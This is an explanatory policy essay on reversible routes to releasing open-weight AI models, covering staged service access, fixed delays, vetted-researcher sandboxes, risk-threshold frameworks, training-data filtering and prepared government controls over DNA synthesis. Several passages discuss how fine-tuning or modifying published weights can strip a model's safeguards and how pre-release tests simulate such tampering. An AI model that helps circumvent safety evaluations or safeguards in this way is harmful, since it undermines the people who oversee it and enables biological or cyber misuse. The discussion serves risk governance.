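*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, would like to release stronger models. It would first offer a model as a service to a limited group, then to the public with monitoring, and might later release the weights. At an intermediate stage, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Thinking Machines says this captures most of the benefits of openness while still letting the company watch for misuse and cut people off. It admits that fine-tuning lets a malicious customer get more out of the model than they could by only asking it questions. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

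No stage leads automatically to the next. But Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving on or what should stop a release, and those are the hardest parts of the plan.

In August 2026, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks might be enough to repair some software, but DNA suppliers needed about ten months to distribute the patch for redesigned proteins. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the two-week figure on the day of the announcement, while Z.ai was still testing its controls. The company seems to have chosen the length of the delay before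 it had the results, so the delay gives time to prepare, but it is doubtful as a test that the model could fail.

A developer could also adopt a fixed delay for every model, such as publishing the weights a year after launch. xAI did something similar when it published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after launching Grok 2. Users know when they will get the weights, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. For biology, though, a fixed schedule is a serious weakness, because the developer would publish the weights whatever the tests showed. A model that is a year behind the frontier in 2028 may be far more capable than anything available in 2026.

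### Access for vetted researchers

Özcan and colleagues propose restricted access for models that are too dangerous to publish but have clear scientific value. In one version, approved researchers download the weights after an application process similar to UK Biobank's for health data. In the other, they use the model in a controlled system, called a sandbox, without receiving the weights.

Downloads keep the choice open much less reliably than a sandbox does, because they depend on every recipient keeping the file secure. Meta's first LLaMA leaked within weeks of going to approved researchers. A developer can ban a careless researcher but can't get the file back. A sandbox can still let researchers study a model's internals, if the developer builds it that way. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements need continuing money, monitoring and infrastructure. Researchers also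 give up the freedom to work without the developer's permission.

### Release below a tested threshold

Özcan and colleagues at CFG propose restricted access as one level of a broader scheme, in which developers can release a model more openly if they demonstrate more safety. Most models would stay open. Models above a danger threshold would go only to vetted users, and developers would withhold any model they couldn't release safely.

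The scheme would have national AI safety institutes set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to evidence. Özcan and colleagues also want institutes in different countries to coordinate, since people can download a model anywhere.

A more detailed proposal came in November 2026 from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to publish the weights. They ask developers to consider four things together:

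- where and how people will run the model;
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's;
- what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by modifying them;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three exceed what society can absorb. The framework then sorts models into zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
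|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, if the risk is acceptable even from maliciously modified versions |
| Yellow | Uses staged release, vetted access or a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights |
| Red | Suspends or postpones release |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can undo the release, and the framework relies on hosting sites and other parts of society to limit the harm.

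Tse and colleagues count compulsory DNA screening as part of society's resilience, which brings the materials-first argument into the release decision. A model could be too dangerous to release in 2026 but acceptable once screening improves. That seems the right way to connect the two controls, but the framework judges resilience at the time of release, and release is permanent. Screening can weaken afterwards, as American screening policy did in May 2025. The weights also reach every country at once, so for a contagious disease, screening in the country where it is weakest may matter more than screening in the developer's own country.

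The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That recommendation has the same weakness as a fixed delay, because the frontier keeps advancing while the difficulty of growing a virus stays the same.

### Can anyone test for the threshold?

A threshold only works if developers measure the right thing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model may pass its tests while versions other people make from it would fail, and nobody has to check those versions before using them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to simulate tampering before release and give auditors full access to the weights.

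Few developers run tests suited to open weights yet. Only one of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met all their criteria for such testing, which they call "proportional evaluation", so for most releases there would have been little evidence on which to apply a threshold rule.

Thinking Machines trained versions of the Inkling model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with biological, chemical or hacking tasks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. However, Thinking Machines' test mainly measured marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. A series of models can each pass such a test by adding only a little risk, even as the total grows.

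It is also unclear who should decide whether to release a model's weights. OpenAI made that decision itself for gpt-oss. It asked outside reviewers to examine its testing methods, but one of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights (METR, 2025).

### Publishing everything except the dangerous part

Filtering the training data lets a developer release a model immediately with most of its abilities. Thinking Machines thinks this may suit biology particularly well, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. It accepts that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. Putting that knowledge in a removable part of the weights would let vetted users keep it, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated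 the technique only at small scale.

Access to the material that a developer filtered out also matters. Guerra told Axios that she wants tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, with legitimate scientists able to use them. This could make filtering harder to undo if the data isn't already public. She acknowledges that biologists have mostly kept their data open for good reasons.

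### Rivals abroad, and restrictions that never end

Two objections apply to all of these arrangements. A developer in another country may publish an equivalent model anyway, and a restriction introduced as temporary may stay in place.

| Arrangement | If a capable developer abroad publishes | Could the restriction become permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Service first, weights later | Later stages protect little, but defenders have had early access | Yes, if nobody says what evidence would end it |
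| Fixed delay | The rest of the delay achieves little | Unlikely, because it ends on a set date |
| Vetted researchers | Everyone else can use the rival's model | Yes, since nobody has to admit more people |
| Tested threshold | Developers come under pressure to raise it | Yes, deliberately, for the most dangerous models |
| Version without dangerous knowledge | Attackers use the rival's model, while other users have lost little | Yes, but only for the missing knowledge |

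The filtered version looks best if a rival is likely to publish soon, because the public gets the rest of the model without waiting. Under the other arrangements, a developer could promise to lift the restriction once someone else publishes an equally capable model. That would avoid pointless delay, but it would also let the least careful developer decide for everyone when to release. The promise should at least depend on a comparison of the models' biology capabilities, since a rival's model can match on general tests and still be well behind on tests of dangerous biological skills.

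Rivals abroad don't always publish immediately. eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify a delayed release on safety grounds. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, because Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai. A two-week delay over hacking is also a small concession. Tech Policy Press suggests that the United States could gain leverage by requiring every model on its market, open or closed, to meet the same safety rules. That might influence developers, but only those that want American customers.

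Experience with temporary restrictions is mixed. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 and published it nine months later. But Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the decision to hold it back as a sign of the company's coming retreat from open releases, and OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing a procedure for reviewing such work.

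One remedy is to make every restriction expire unless someone renews it and publishes the reasons. This can fail, as it did when Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act that were originally due to expire at the end of 2005. An expiry date is still better than letting a restriction continue unexamined, because someone has to defend it.

### The 2024 advice to watch and be ready

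The US government once considered a formal policy of keeping the choice open. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report ordered by President Biden on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, judge it against indicators chosen in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models' weights.

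After President Trump withdrew Biden's order, his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. The government has continued part of the monitoring, for example through CAISI's tests of Chinese models, but has done much less to prepare to act on the results. By August 2026, it had a voluntary safety review for advanced models that apparently excluded open-weight ones, according to Tech Policy Press.

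The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends excluding open-weight models from review. A review of a closed model examines one product that its developer controls, whereas other people can change an open-weight model after release. This difference is a good reason to doubt a review that tests only the original version, but a weaker reason to have no review, because reviewers can test modified versions too.

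The 2024 advice also had a gap, because officials can't recall a published model, whatever monitoring finds. Watching and waiting would work only if officials tested closed models and acted before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

### Powers over supplies, prepared in advance

Governments can tighten physical controls much faster if a law already lets them. The 2002 US law on registration requires health officials to review their list of pathogens at least every two years and lets them add to it without going back to Congress. In November 2021 they added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The change took effect immediately, and the public could comment afterwards.

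Export law allows temporary controls. The Commerce Department can require licences to export an item that isn't on its control list for one year, and can extend the requirement up to twice, by a year each time. It used this power in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. The time limit guards against a permanent restriction, but the power covers only exports, not domestic sales.

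For synthetic DNA, NIST can update its list of dangerous sequences under NSTM-6, but only for buyers with federal money. ARI's proposed process would allow updates for all buyers if Congress made it law. An emergency power could resemble the one in drug law, which lets American officials ban a new drug for two years while they study it and extend the ban by one year. No American agency appears to have an equivalent power over DNA orders from private customers.

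Agreed triggers are also still an idea on the supply side. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on RAND exercises about advanced AI and proposes early-warning systems and government playbooks, which would settle some responses before a crisis. A trigger would go further by committing officials to a particular change, such as requiring suppliers to check shorter pieces of DNA once any model passes a difficult, unpublished biology test.

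A closed model would probably pass such a test first, so suppliers would get some warning before an open-weight model could do the same. In 2026 that warning would have been about two to seven months, if open-weight models lag in biology by as much as they do in hacking and general ability. Suppliers would need to write and test the stricter checks in advance so that they could switch them on as soon as the trigger was met.
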